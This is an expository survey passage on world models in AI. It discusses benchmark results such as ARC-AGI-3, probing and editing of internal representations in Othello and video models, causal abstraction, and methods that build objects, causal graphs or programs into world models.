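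The models were also slow to give up a wrong rule. In the filling-in tasks, they sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the new frames contradicted a rule they had inferred, and then used that rule anyway. More computation did not reliably help, since scores rose steadily with the cost of the model in only 25 of the 43 environments. Warrier and colleagues do not claim that resetting causes better learning. Testing that would require varying how often people or models reset.

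### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small games in which players have to discover the goal as well as the rules. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. The games rely on basic ideas such as persistent objects, gravity and bouncing, and leave out words, numbers and recognisable pictures. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public, and the designers deliberately gave the private ones different mechanics.

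The score depends on the number of actions, so that trying everything does not pay. For each level, it is

level score = (actions a person needed / actions the system needed)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. If people needed 10 actions and a system needed 20, it gets 25%. The testers stop a system at five times the human figure, when the score would be down to 4%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

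According to *VISTA* (2026), the human baseline comes from 486 members of the public who took part in 90-minute sessions, with ten people trying each game. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of those ten completed every level. The number of actions "a person needed" is the upper median among players who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up.

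In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Eight months later, one scored 100%:

| Model, in order of release | ARC Prize's standard setup | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

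The latest standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The latest high scores come from the ARC Prize results page, which also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%.

Much of the difference between the columns comes from memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the other setup preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI made a similar change. People remember between moves what they have just worked out, so the second column is the fairer comparison with them. The first column measures how well a model plays when it has to rely on its own notes about what it has learned.

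GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Those rules are literally a world model, written during play for an environment that no text describes.

Practice on similar puzzles may account for part of the rise. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. When the foundation gave Gemini 3 grids of numbers without saying where they came from, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own code for turning numbers into colours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test on Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common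 mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model.

That check covers one model from July, and a model can be familiar with a genre without knowing the rules of a particular game. Near-perfect scores on private games are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat causal facts. The scores are weaker evidence that passive learning is enough, because companies now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the models act and get feedback. They also make AutumnBench's gap between people and 2025 models a poor guide to what current models can do.

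The games are also an unusually easy setting for learning about causes. Nothing changes until the player acts, so each change on the screen results from the player's last action. The model chooses that action itself, which avoids the confounding in the braking log. It also has to learn only the rules needed to win, whereas AutumnBench includes several kinds of question about the same world.

### Knowing the answer and giving it every time

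The same generation of models still makes mistakes on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 such questions, in 136 families of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they solved every family at least once. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

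Two hypothetical models show why all three figures matter. The first always gets 3% of the questions wrong because it lacks the knowledge to answer them. The second can answer every question but makes random errors on 3% of its tries. Both score 97% on single tries. With four tries per question, the first still answers 97% of the questions correctly at least once, and the same 97% all four times. The second answers almost every question correctly at least once, but only 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, correctly all four times.

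The best real models look more like a model that has the relevant knowledge but applies it inconsistently than one that lacks it. Asking an inconsistent model several times and taking its most common answer would remove many of its mistakes, but this would not help a model that lacks the knowledge.

Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, and it answered that the metal is heavier. When they added that most people say this, followed by the words "but in reality", GPT-3 answered that the two weigh the same. The added words contained no new fact about weight, so GPT-3 already had the knowledge but needed a hint to use it.

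Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model may miscount the steaming mugs in a scene even if it can correctly state that hot coffee steams. As with the vision-language model on FlipTest, the models often misread the state of the scene, which better knowledge of physics would not have fixed.

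The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Only 24 of the 544 questions test causal and counterfactual reasoning (two families) or commonsense physics (four families), so the 86% does not measure everyday physical knowledge.

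Even a much lower error rate would matter to an agent that has to make many simple judgments in a row. If each judgment is right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting 100 of them right is 37%.

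## What it takes to read a world model from the inside

A test score shows how often a model makes mistakes like these, but not why. Someone who could read the model's internal estimate of a scene could tell whether it had miscounted the mugs or learned a wrong rule about steam, and might predict which new scenes will lead to errors.

A network's internal activity consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers, though, and researchers mean different things when they report finding physics in them. Their claims meet one or more of four demands, each stricter than the last. Suppose that a video model predicts whether a box at the edge of a table will fall:

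1. Decoding: someone can work out the box's overhang from the network's internal activity.
2. Use: the network's prediction depends on that signal, so changing the signal changes the prediction in the right way.
3. Dynamics: when the model runs forward, the signal changes as the real overhang would, even after somebody has edited it.
4. A written rule: someone can write down how the network gets from the signal to its prediction, and the rule correctly forecasts what the network does in new scenes.

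Extracting transition probabilities from an agent's choices meets none of these demands, because it never looks at the internal activity.

### Decoding the board from an Othello network

Othello is a good starting point because anyone can compute the true state of the board from the list of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, with no information about the board. The move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also trained a network without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which excluded a quarter of all games. Its error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

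They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the network's activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A small two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong in the seventh layer, compared with 26% on an untrained network. The untrained network is a necessary baseline because even random weights pass on some information about the moves.

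*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probe had failed because it was trained to predict whether each disc was black or white, while the network represents whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The players alternate, so the same signal means black on one turn and white on the next, and no fixed weighted sum can convert it to a colour. About half the squares are filled in an average position, so a probe that found the filled squares and guessed their colours would get about 25% of squares wrong, which is close to the failed probe's error rate. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares.

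That figure is for single squares. If the errors were independent, all 64 squares would be right in about 77% of positions.

The finding holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with very similar internal features.

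### Why a probe can find what a network ignores

A network can hold information without using it to predict anything, just as a photograph of a box on a table lets someone measure the box's overhang with a ruler but makes no predictions itself. For example, the network may carry the box's colour through every layer simply because the colour was in the input.

A powerful probe can also succeed by calculating something the network never calculates. For example, if the network stores only the positions of the box's corners and of the table's edge, a probe with a few layers can learn to calculate the overhang from them.

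*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* compares video models and shows how much the choice of probe matters. It trained probes to classify videos as physically plausible or implausible. The videos came in similar pairs, one of each kind, and a pair counted only if the probe classified both correctly. The linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activity averaged over the whole clip, while the attentive probe receives every patch of every frame and can learn to relate them over time.

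| Model | Training method | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | predicts latent representations | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | fills in missing pixels | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | generates video by removing noise | 50.2% | 83.0% |

The generator ranked first with a linear probe but last with an attentive one. On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE did best with the attentive probe, so no training method did best in every comparison.

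Two controls make these scores more informative. When the researchers shuffled the labels within each pair before training, the attentive probes solved only 9% to 17% of pairs, so their flexibility alone can't explain their original scores. Shuffling the order of the frames lowered their scores on the video pairs by 14 to 49 percentage points. On IntPhys 2, however, the score of the probe on V-JEPA 2.1 didn't drop, so that probe can't have relied on the order of events. The study meets the first demand and claims no more than that.

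In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) tried to make the readings easier to inspect by turning V-JEPA 2's activity into symbols. The method sorts the activity for each patch of a video into one of eight clusters and uses that video's most common cluster as its symbol. The encoder stays frozen and the clustering uses no labels, so any difference in symbols between two kinds of video must come from differences in V-JEPA 2's activity.

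The symbols differed little between actions, and symbol 5 was the most common for every one. Nearly all archery videos and about 90% of bowling videos got symbol 5, and the remaining bowling videos got symbol 4. Liu had nine or ten videos of each action, so the remaining 10% amounts to about one video. The significance tests give very small p-values, but Liu acknowledges that the tests treat patches from the same video as independent. The comparison was meant to isolate grip angle, but archery and bowling also differ in setting, equipment and background. This is weak evidence even for the first demand, because Liu did not decode any physical variable.

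### Why clean scenes mislead

Most tests of this kind use a single object in front of a fixed camera. Mehta and Baviskar (2026) found in *CALIPER* that such scenes can make any encoder look good, even an untrained one.

In Mehta and Baviskar's test, a puck hits a box of unknown mass and friction twice at known speeds, and two clips show how far the box slides. A third clip stops at the moment of contact, and a linear readout of a frozen encoder's activity must predict how far the box slides this time. The box's appearance gives no clue to its mass or friction, so the readout needs the first two clips. Those clips improved the prediction, but the improvement disappeared when they were replaced with clips of a different box.

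They ran this on 2,000 simulated episodes, in two versions. The clean version had a fixed camera and an otherwise empty table. In the varied version, the camera position, the lighting, the floor colour and two extra objects changed with every clip, but the physics stayed the same. They also had the readout choose a speed that would push the box a given distance:

| What the readout receives | R² in the clean scene | R² in the varied scene | Median miss in the varied scene |
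|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 mm |
| Differences between frames | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 mm |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 mm |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 mm |
| VC-1, which encodes each frame separately | 0.985 | 0.712 | 13.2 mm |
| Untrained network | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 mm |
| Push speed only | 0.524 | 0.514 | 19.0 mm |

With a fixed camera, each sliding distance produces its own pattern of pixels, and a weighted sum can recover the distance from almost any encoding of that pattern. The encoders could therefore be ranked only on the varied scene, and even there, simply subtracting one frame from the next beat every pretrained encoder except V-JEPA 2. Mehta and Baviskar suspect that they varied the camera too little to make subtraction fail.

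They also tested whether predictions depended on a quantity that a probe could decode. They removed mass from each representation by deleting the directions from which a linear probe could read it, then refitted the readout. A probe had read mass from the raw pixels of the clean scene with an R² of 0.983, yet removing mass lowered the R² of the predictions by only 0.001. In the varied scene, removing mass lowered it by 0.350. The clean scene shows the box's position in every frame, so the readout could use other numbers instead. Whether a prediction depends on a quantity can therefore change with the scene, even when the representation stays the same.

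Probe scores can also change for reasons unrelated to physics. A probe on the untrained network read friction with an R² of 0.361 from the average of the frames and 0.672 from the frames side by side. The second score is higher than VC-1's score with averaged frames, but the untrained network's predictions of the slide did not improve.

Mehta and Baviskar recommend three checks for any benchmark of this kind. Its designers should simulate each change to the scene and confirm that it affects the outcome. They should also report scores for an untrained network and for raw pixels. Anyone who claims that a representation uses a quantity should test the claim by swapping or erasing that quantity. An earlier benchmark of theirs failed the first check in 13 of 20 combinations of task and property. In several of these, a falling object's mass or friction could not affect where it landed.

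CALIPER meets the first requirement with better controls than the other video studies. Its swaps and erasures show what the added readout relies on, but Mehta and Baviskar did not test what V-JEPA 2's own predictor relies on.

### Editing the board

To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change it and watch the network's own output. Li and colleagues did this with their Othello network by adjusting its activity in small steps until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from white to black, and stayed the same for the rest of the board. They had to repeat the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc from unedited information.

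Li and colleagues then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones as errors. Without the edit, the predictions fitted the old board and contained 2.68 errors on average; the edit reduced this to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The researchers had trained the probe only on boards, not moves, so the edit didn't specify any moves, and the network computed them from the changed board.

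Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activity in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02.

Edits can also explain individual predictions. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and measured how much each change lowered the probability of the network's chosen move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with the largest effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect of a network that had learned some strategy.

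The network seems to combine its representation of the board with shortcuts to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. A shortcut may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But when the researchers edited the board representation in late positions, the predicted moves still changed accordingly, with 0.112 errors on average.

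Othello therefore meets the second demand for the task the network was trained on. This is compatible with Vafa and colleagues' results, which concern what a network builds on when it learns a new task.

### Copying a signal from one run to another

Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied a more systematic test, called causal abstraction, to neural networks. It starts with a simple, hand-written causal model, such as one in which whether a box falls depends on its overhang and not on its colour. Each variable is then matched to the part of the network's activity that is supposed to represent it. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the model always has the same effect on the outcome as changing the matching activity in the network.

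Researchers usually make these changes by interchange intervention, which means copying activity from one run of the network into another. Suppose a red box's overhang from a table is 2 mm short of the tipping point, and a blue box's is 3 mm past it. The network correctly predicts that the red box stays and the blue one falls. We run it on the red box again, but replace the activity that supposedly represents overhang with the activity from the blue box's run. If the mapping is right, the prediction should change to "falls". If we copy the activity for colour instead, the prediction should still be "stays". Researchers repeat this with many pairs and count how often the network's prediction matches the causal model's.

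The test is only as demanding as the causal model. In this example, a signal that meant no more than "falls" or "stays" would pass, although it contains no measurement. To rule it out, we can place a weight on the part of the red box that rests on the table, so that the box could overhang by 4 mm more before falling. The overhang copied from the blue box is then 1 mm too little:

| What we copy into the red box's run | Prediction if the signal is the overhang | Prediction if the signal is only the verdict |
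|---|---|---|
| Colour from the blue box | stays | stays |
| Signal from the blue box (3 mm too much) | falls | falls |
| Same signal, with a weight on the red box | stays | falls |
| Signal from a third box (8 mm too much), with a weight on the red box | falls | falls |

Only the third row separates the two. A good test therefore needs cases in which the proposed variable has to combine with something else.

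### A mapping that can match anything

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which activity stands for the overhang, so researchers have to search for the mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Passing the test would then provide no evidence about how the network works.

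The box example shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose the network's activity is at least slightly different for every video. An unlimited mapping can then identify the video from the activity and output the box's true overhang as the value of the network's overhang variable. When we set that variable to 3 mm too much, the mapping can output any activity that makes the network answer "falls". The network's answers would match the causal model's every time, but all the knowledge about overhangs would be in the mapping.

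The usual defence is to allow only linear mappings, which are too simple to do much of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues note that most interpretability papers already do this. The restriction rests on the assumption that networks store each quantity along a direction in their activity, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Without the restriction, they see no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. They conclude that causal abstraction is informative only when combined with assumptions about how networks store information.

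The Othello results give some support to both sides. A search limited to linear probes for black and white would have missed the board state, which a two-layer probe found. Nanda and colleagues later found a linear description, and adding a single direction was then enough to change the model's moves. Such a simple edit could hardly have supplied the rules of Othello.

Another defence is to fit the mapping on some boxes and test it on others. This exposes a mapping that only looks up answers, because it has no entry for a new box, but not one that has learned to measure overhangs from the network's record of the image. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network can help detect the second kind, because a mapping that does equally well on random weights must be computing the answer itself. The proof still holds for unlimited mappings, but together these precautions make it harder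 for a mapping to succeed without relying on what the network has learned.

### Edits to video models

Nobody has yet edited a large video model's internal representation of physics and checked the model's own predictions as thoroughly as Li and colleagues did for Othello. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, where they probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 using IntPhys and simulated videos of a single rolling ball.

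The ball's speed could be decoded from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. At the same depth, the accuracy of probes on V-JEPA 2 at classifying events as possible or impossible rose from chance to between 85% and 95%. Both kinds of information were clearest in the middle layers and weaker near the output. This may matter for V-JEPA 2's predictions, because its predictor works from the encoder's output.

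They then looked for the components responsible. At this depth, some of the network's attention heads, which pass information between patches, concentrate on patches that are close together in space and time. Suppressing this local attention had a large effect:

| Local attention suppressed | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible event | Recognising objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
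| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Between nearby frames | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| In space and time together | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

So the network needs local attention to produce information about motion, but hardly needs it to recognise objects. The scores again come from probes, so they show what information reaches the later layers, not whether V-JEPA 2 uses it to predict the ball's path.

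Joseph and colleagues found that direction is spread over 40 to 50 separate dimensions. When they tried to steer it, changing one dimension left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing all of them together brought it to within half a degree. Checking whether the edit makes V-JEPA 2's predictor expect the ball somewhere else would be more informative than decoding the direction again.

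Joseph and colleagues conclude that these models do not work like a physics engine, which keeps a few variables such as velocity and uses them for every task. Their main evidence is that the activity encoding direction barely overlaps with the activity separating possible from impossible events. This shows that the network stores the two separately. It doesn't quite rule out that the network computes one from the other, since a calculator also stores its answer separately from the numbers it added. Their work clearly meets the first demand and partly meets the second.

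*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) claims to have directly controlled a smaller VideoMAE's judgments about physics. Alam trained a linear probe on the network's fifth layer to separate possible from impossible events, which it did with 70.1% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the network's activity then made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify them all as possible.

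This result follows from arithmetic. A linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the activity, w the probe's weights and b a constant, and classifies a video as impossible when the total is above zero. Adding α units of activity in the direction of w raises the total by α times the length of w, whatever the network has learned. A large enough α therefore makes the probe classify every video as impossible.

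Alam also reports that the edit works only up to the fifth layer, and infers that the network represents physics there. But the probe reads the fifth layer, so edits to later layers can't affect it. A probe on the first layer was also almost as accurate, at 69.8%. The work therefore meets the first demand only weakly and provides no evidence on the second. To meet the second, it would have to show that the edit changes something the network itself predicts, such as the pixels it fills in.

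### Whether the internal state moves as the real one does

The third demand applies to models that step forward in time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's latent rollout consistency, together with their probes, tests it for states that the encoder produces from real observations. A stronger test would edit the state first. Suppose a model represents a cart at 1 metre, moving at 0.5 metres per second with nothing pushing or slowing it. After 0.2 seconds, a probe on the latent state should give 1.1 metres. If we raise the velocity signal to 1 metre per second and run the model again from the same position, the probe should give 1.2 metres. If it still gives 1.1, the model computes the cart's motion from something else, and the signal we decoded as velocity is only a by-product.

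None of the video studies above meets the third demand. Joseph and colleagues, for example, examined frozen encoders, which describe a clip but do not predict what happens next. The orbit network that saw only two positions does make predictions, and a probe could read the force from it almost perfectly. But reading the force meets only the first demand. To meet the third, someone would have to change the network's internal representation of the force and check that the planet's predicted path bends by the right amount.

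The Othello network meets part of the demand, although it recomputes the board at every turn instead of updating a stored one. Updating would take about one layer for each of up to 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers. Probes read each board almost correctly, so the boards they read after successive moves still follow the rules closely. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents which discs the latest move has flipped. When they removed that signal for one disc, the predicted moves mostly matched a board on which the disc had not flipped, with 0.486 errors compared with 1.686 without the edit. But both groups scored only the next move after an edit, so they did not test whether later boards followed from the edited one.

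### Writing the rule down

In Othello, a new disc flips any unbroken line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the same colour. The network does not appear to have learned this as a single rule. Researchers who analysed the network's internals in 2024 concluded that it probably uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a small part of the board.

One of its neurons, for example, responds when a player has just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then shifts the network's representation of the board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to these squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm.

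The earlier findings still hold. The network has an internal board and uses it, even if thousands of local rules produce it. But having local rules instead of a general one matters in unfamiliar situations. Someone who knows the general rule could play on a larger board straight away, whereas rules tied to particular squares would not cover the added squares.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to write down these local rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that uses up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move to predict how strongly the neuron responds. They then converted the tree into a readable rule. A typical condition is that one square is empty, the next along the diagonal holds an opponent's disc and the one after that holds the player's own. In the fifth layer, the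 trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

To check that the rules captured what the neurons do, Singh and colleagues replaced the neurons with their trees, one layer after another. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, so the rules can replace the neurons. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy dropped sharply, so the network does depend on what these neurons compute.

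They also used the rules to forecast the effect of damage. For each square, they chose one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose rules mention it. The network should then become less likely to predict the move when that pattern makes it legal, but not when a different pattern does. Outside the central 16 squares, the results were:

| Effect on the probability of the move | Legal through the chosen pattern | Legal through a different pattern |
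|---|---|---|
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The rules therefore predict which moves will lose probability, on games that Singh and colleagues had set aside for testing. But in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, which suggests that the network has other ways of detecting it. More than half the neurons in the layer have no accurate short rule. Some may depend on more squares than four questions can cover, and others may not follow rules of this kind.

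This is the closest any of these studies comes to meeting the fourth demand, and it covers only part of one network for one game. The test games also resemble the training games. A harder test of the written rules would use the board positions from Li and colleagues that legal play cannot reach.

It is unclear how to repeat this for a video model. Singh and colleagues could fit their trees because they already knew which variables to use, namely whether each of the 64 squares is empty, "mine" or "yours". For a model trained on kitchen videos, someone would first have to list the objects and properties that the rules should use.

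## Building objects, causal graphs and programs into the model

Writing down a kitchen model's rules first requires a list of objects and properties. Designers can build these into the model instead of searching a finished network for them. They can give the network a separate slot for each object, send its predictions through a causal graph, or have a language model write the world model as a program. Each method makes part of the model easier to read but does not always make its predictions more accurate, and some of the reported gains come from other changes the researchers made at the same time.

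### Hiding whole objects during training

A rolling ball's last few positions usually predict its next one well, so a network can predict accurately most of the time while ignoring the other balls. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, designed a training task that makes this harder. They start with a frozen encoder that turns each frame of a video into a few slots, each of which ideally describes one object. They then train a predictor as follows:

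1. Pick some objects and hide their slots throughout the recent past, except in the earliest frame, which identifies the missing object.
2. Have the predictor fill in the hidden slots from the other objects, and from the agent's actions if there are any.
3. Have it forecast every slot in the next few frames.

If a hidden ball hit another one, the evidence is in how the other ball moved. After training, the predictor receives every object's past.

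Nam and colleagues tested this on CLEVRER, a set of animated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Its counterfactual questions ask, for instance, what would have happened if one of the objects had not been there. The table gives the share of these questions that the system got right, for two encoders that divide each scene into seven slots:

| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR encoder | SAVi encoder |
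|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% |

The models in each column differ only in how many objects are hidden, so the comparison isolates the effect of hiding. The best number to hide depends on the encoder, and the SAVi version did worse with four objects hidden than with none. Nam and colleagues suggest that hiding too many objects removes information the predictor needs.

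The counterfactual score is also only an indirect measure of counterfactual simulation. The world model predicts how the actual video continues, and never simulates the scene with an object removed. A second network, trained on CLEVRER's questions, answers them from the predicted slots. The gain therefore shows that the slots contain more information about interactions, but not that the model can simulate what would have happened under different conditions.

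On the block-pushing task Push-T, replacing a planner's grid of image patches with object slots cut its success rate from 91.3% to 60.7%. Also changing the predictor to a joint-embedding design raised the rate to 76.0%, and hiding one object during training raised it further to 88.7%. The object-based planner works with 768 numbers per frame instead of 75,264 and plans faster, taking 673 seconds for 50 attempts compared with 5,763 for the patch-based one.

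Causal-JEPA does not identify causes, and Nam and colleagues do not claim that it does. They use "causal" for predictive links from past to future that stay stable when objects are hidden. Hiding an object from a network is different from moving the object. For example, if we hid the storms in the barometer's region, a network would learn to infer them from the needle, although the needle does not cause them. Nam and colleagues prove that the best predictor must use the smallest set of other variables that carries all the available information about the hidden object. They acknowledge that this set can include variables that are informative only because of an unobserved common cause.

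### Sending predictions through a causal graph

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add an explicit graph to an existing latent model. They train in three stages:

1. Train the encoder and the prediction step in the usual way.
2. Freeze both, and train a module that passes the latent state through a matrix A. Each entry of A represents how strongly one variable affects another.
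3. Freeze the encoder and the module, and retrain the prediction step on a mixture of the original latent state and the module's version of it.

One term in the second stage penalises loops, since a variable in a causal graph cannot be its own cause. With d variables, the penalty is

tr(exp(A ∘ A)) − d

where A ∘ A squares every entry. The trace adds up the strengths of all the paths that lead from a variable back to itself, plus d, so the penalty is zero exactly when there are no loops. Another term trains the module to match the simulator's true state, such as positions and velocities. This ties the module's variables to real quantities, and the paper's identifiability proof depends on it. Nobody has such labels for ordinary video. When Ding and colleagues left this term out of training on a simulation of three bodies under gravity, the share of ordinary next steps that the model recognised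 fell from 91% to 9%.

To test counterfactuals, they change one variable in the simulator, such as by shifting one of the three bodies sideways, and run it forward. The model must then pick the resulting future from a set of candidates. In the best case, adding the module raised the success rate from 11% to 41%. The average over eight base models rose from 12.4% to 23.7%, and two of the eight account for two-thirds of that gain.

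Results on the other three benchmarks were more mixed. Across all 32 comparisons, the counterfactual score rose in 21, stayed the same in one and fell in ten. The largest fall, on the Chemistry benchmark, was from 52.6% to 35.9%. Ordinary prediction sometimes became much worse too. One Chemistry model picked the right next step 99.5% of the time without the module and 16.0% with it.

Ding and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, again on the three bodies:

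| Version | Correct counterfactual future ranked first | Correct ordinary next step ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.5% | 88.0% |
| All three stages | 31.0% | 91.0% |
| Same training without the graph module | 27.7% | 80.0% |

Without the graph module, the model keeps 16.2 of the 19.5 percentage points it gained on counterfactual questions. Most of the gain must therefore come from something else in the extra training, though removing the other ingredients one by one does not show what. The graph module affected ordinary prediction more than the counterfactual questions it was meant for. The full version also has a slightly lower average of 1/rank than the base model (52.2% versus 53.0%), so it ranks the correct future lower when it misses. Small differences here may be noise, since the same base model reached only 15.0% with the module in the paper's main results.

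Readers can inspect the learned matrix. Ding and colleagues compared it with the interactions that the equations of gravity imply for small changes, and found a similar overall pattern of which variables influence which. They did not require the entries to match, and the matrix cannot express how gravity weakens with distance.

### Writing the world model as a program

A program can easily express that, or any other rule somebody can state. In WorldCoder, one of the first systems of this kind, a language model writes a world model in Python and refines it by interacting with the environment. PoE-World (2025) replaces the single program with many short ones that each cover one regularity. It multiplies their weighted predictions, so an agent can add or drop a rule without rewriting the rest.

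Suppose that an agent has written this rule for boxes near the edge of a table:

```
if box.outer_side > table.edge:
    box.falls = True
```

It then meets a box 20 cm wide that sticks out by 4 cm and stays put. The program predicted a fall, and the agent can trace the error to this line. It changes the condition to `box.centre > table.edge` and reruns the program on all its earlier records to make sure that the repair has not broken anything. Later, the same box sticks out by 12 cm, so its centre is 2 cm past the edge. It stays put again, because a book as heavy as the box is lying on it, centred 5 cm inside the edge. The combined centre of mass is 1.5 cm inside. The next repair covers this case:

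```
load = [box] + things_on(box)
if centre_of_mass(load) > table.edge:
    box.falls = True
```

According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a world model written as code produces the same result every time it runs, so people can inspect, replay and verify it separately from the language model that wrote it.

A rule that fits the records can still be wrong. After the first mistake, the agent could have written "falls if it sticks out by more than 10 cm", which is correct for every box 20 cm wide and wrong for all others. A reader may notice the unexplained 10 and try a wider box, but nobody could spot the same problem in a network's weights. *VisualPatchWorld* automates a step of this kind by using short experiments to choose the form of the rule before fitting the numbers. A hand-built physics engine also makes the form of the rule explicit, unlike a neural predictor,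 but is hard to build at scale.

Board games suit the approach better because their rules are already written down. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* has a language model translate the rules and some records of play into Python functions that list the legal moves, update the board and detect the end of the game. A planning algorithm then uses these functions to search ahead.

*Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) combines code with a video generator to simulate visual worlds. A coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes and revises a program that stores the state of a game world and updates positions, collisions and hits. A small renderer draws this state as a coarse video of simple shapes, and the generator, trained for this step on 5.6 hours of gameplay, turns that video into realistic footage. The program can also keep updating events that are off screen, which video generators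 alone tend to freeze. For example, if a player kills a city's ruler and leaves, the program can continue the struggle for succession.

So far, this system has been shown only in example videos, with no measurements. The agent started from existing game code and scenes because agents still struggle to build complicated mechanisms from scratch. The program supplies only coarse positions and paths, and the generator fills in local motion and physical contact from what it learned from video. Whether a cup tips over therefore still depends on the generator, unless someone has written a rule for cups.

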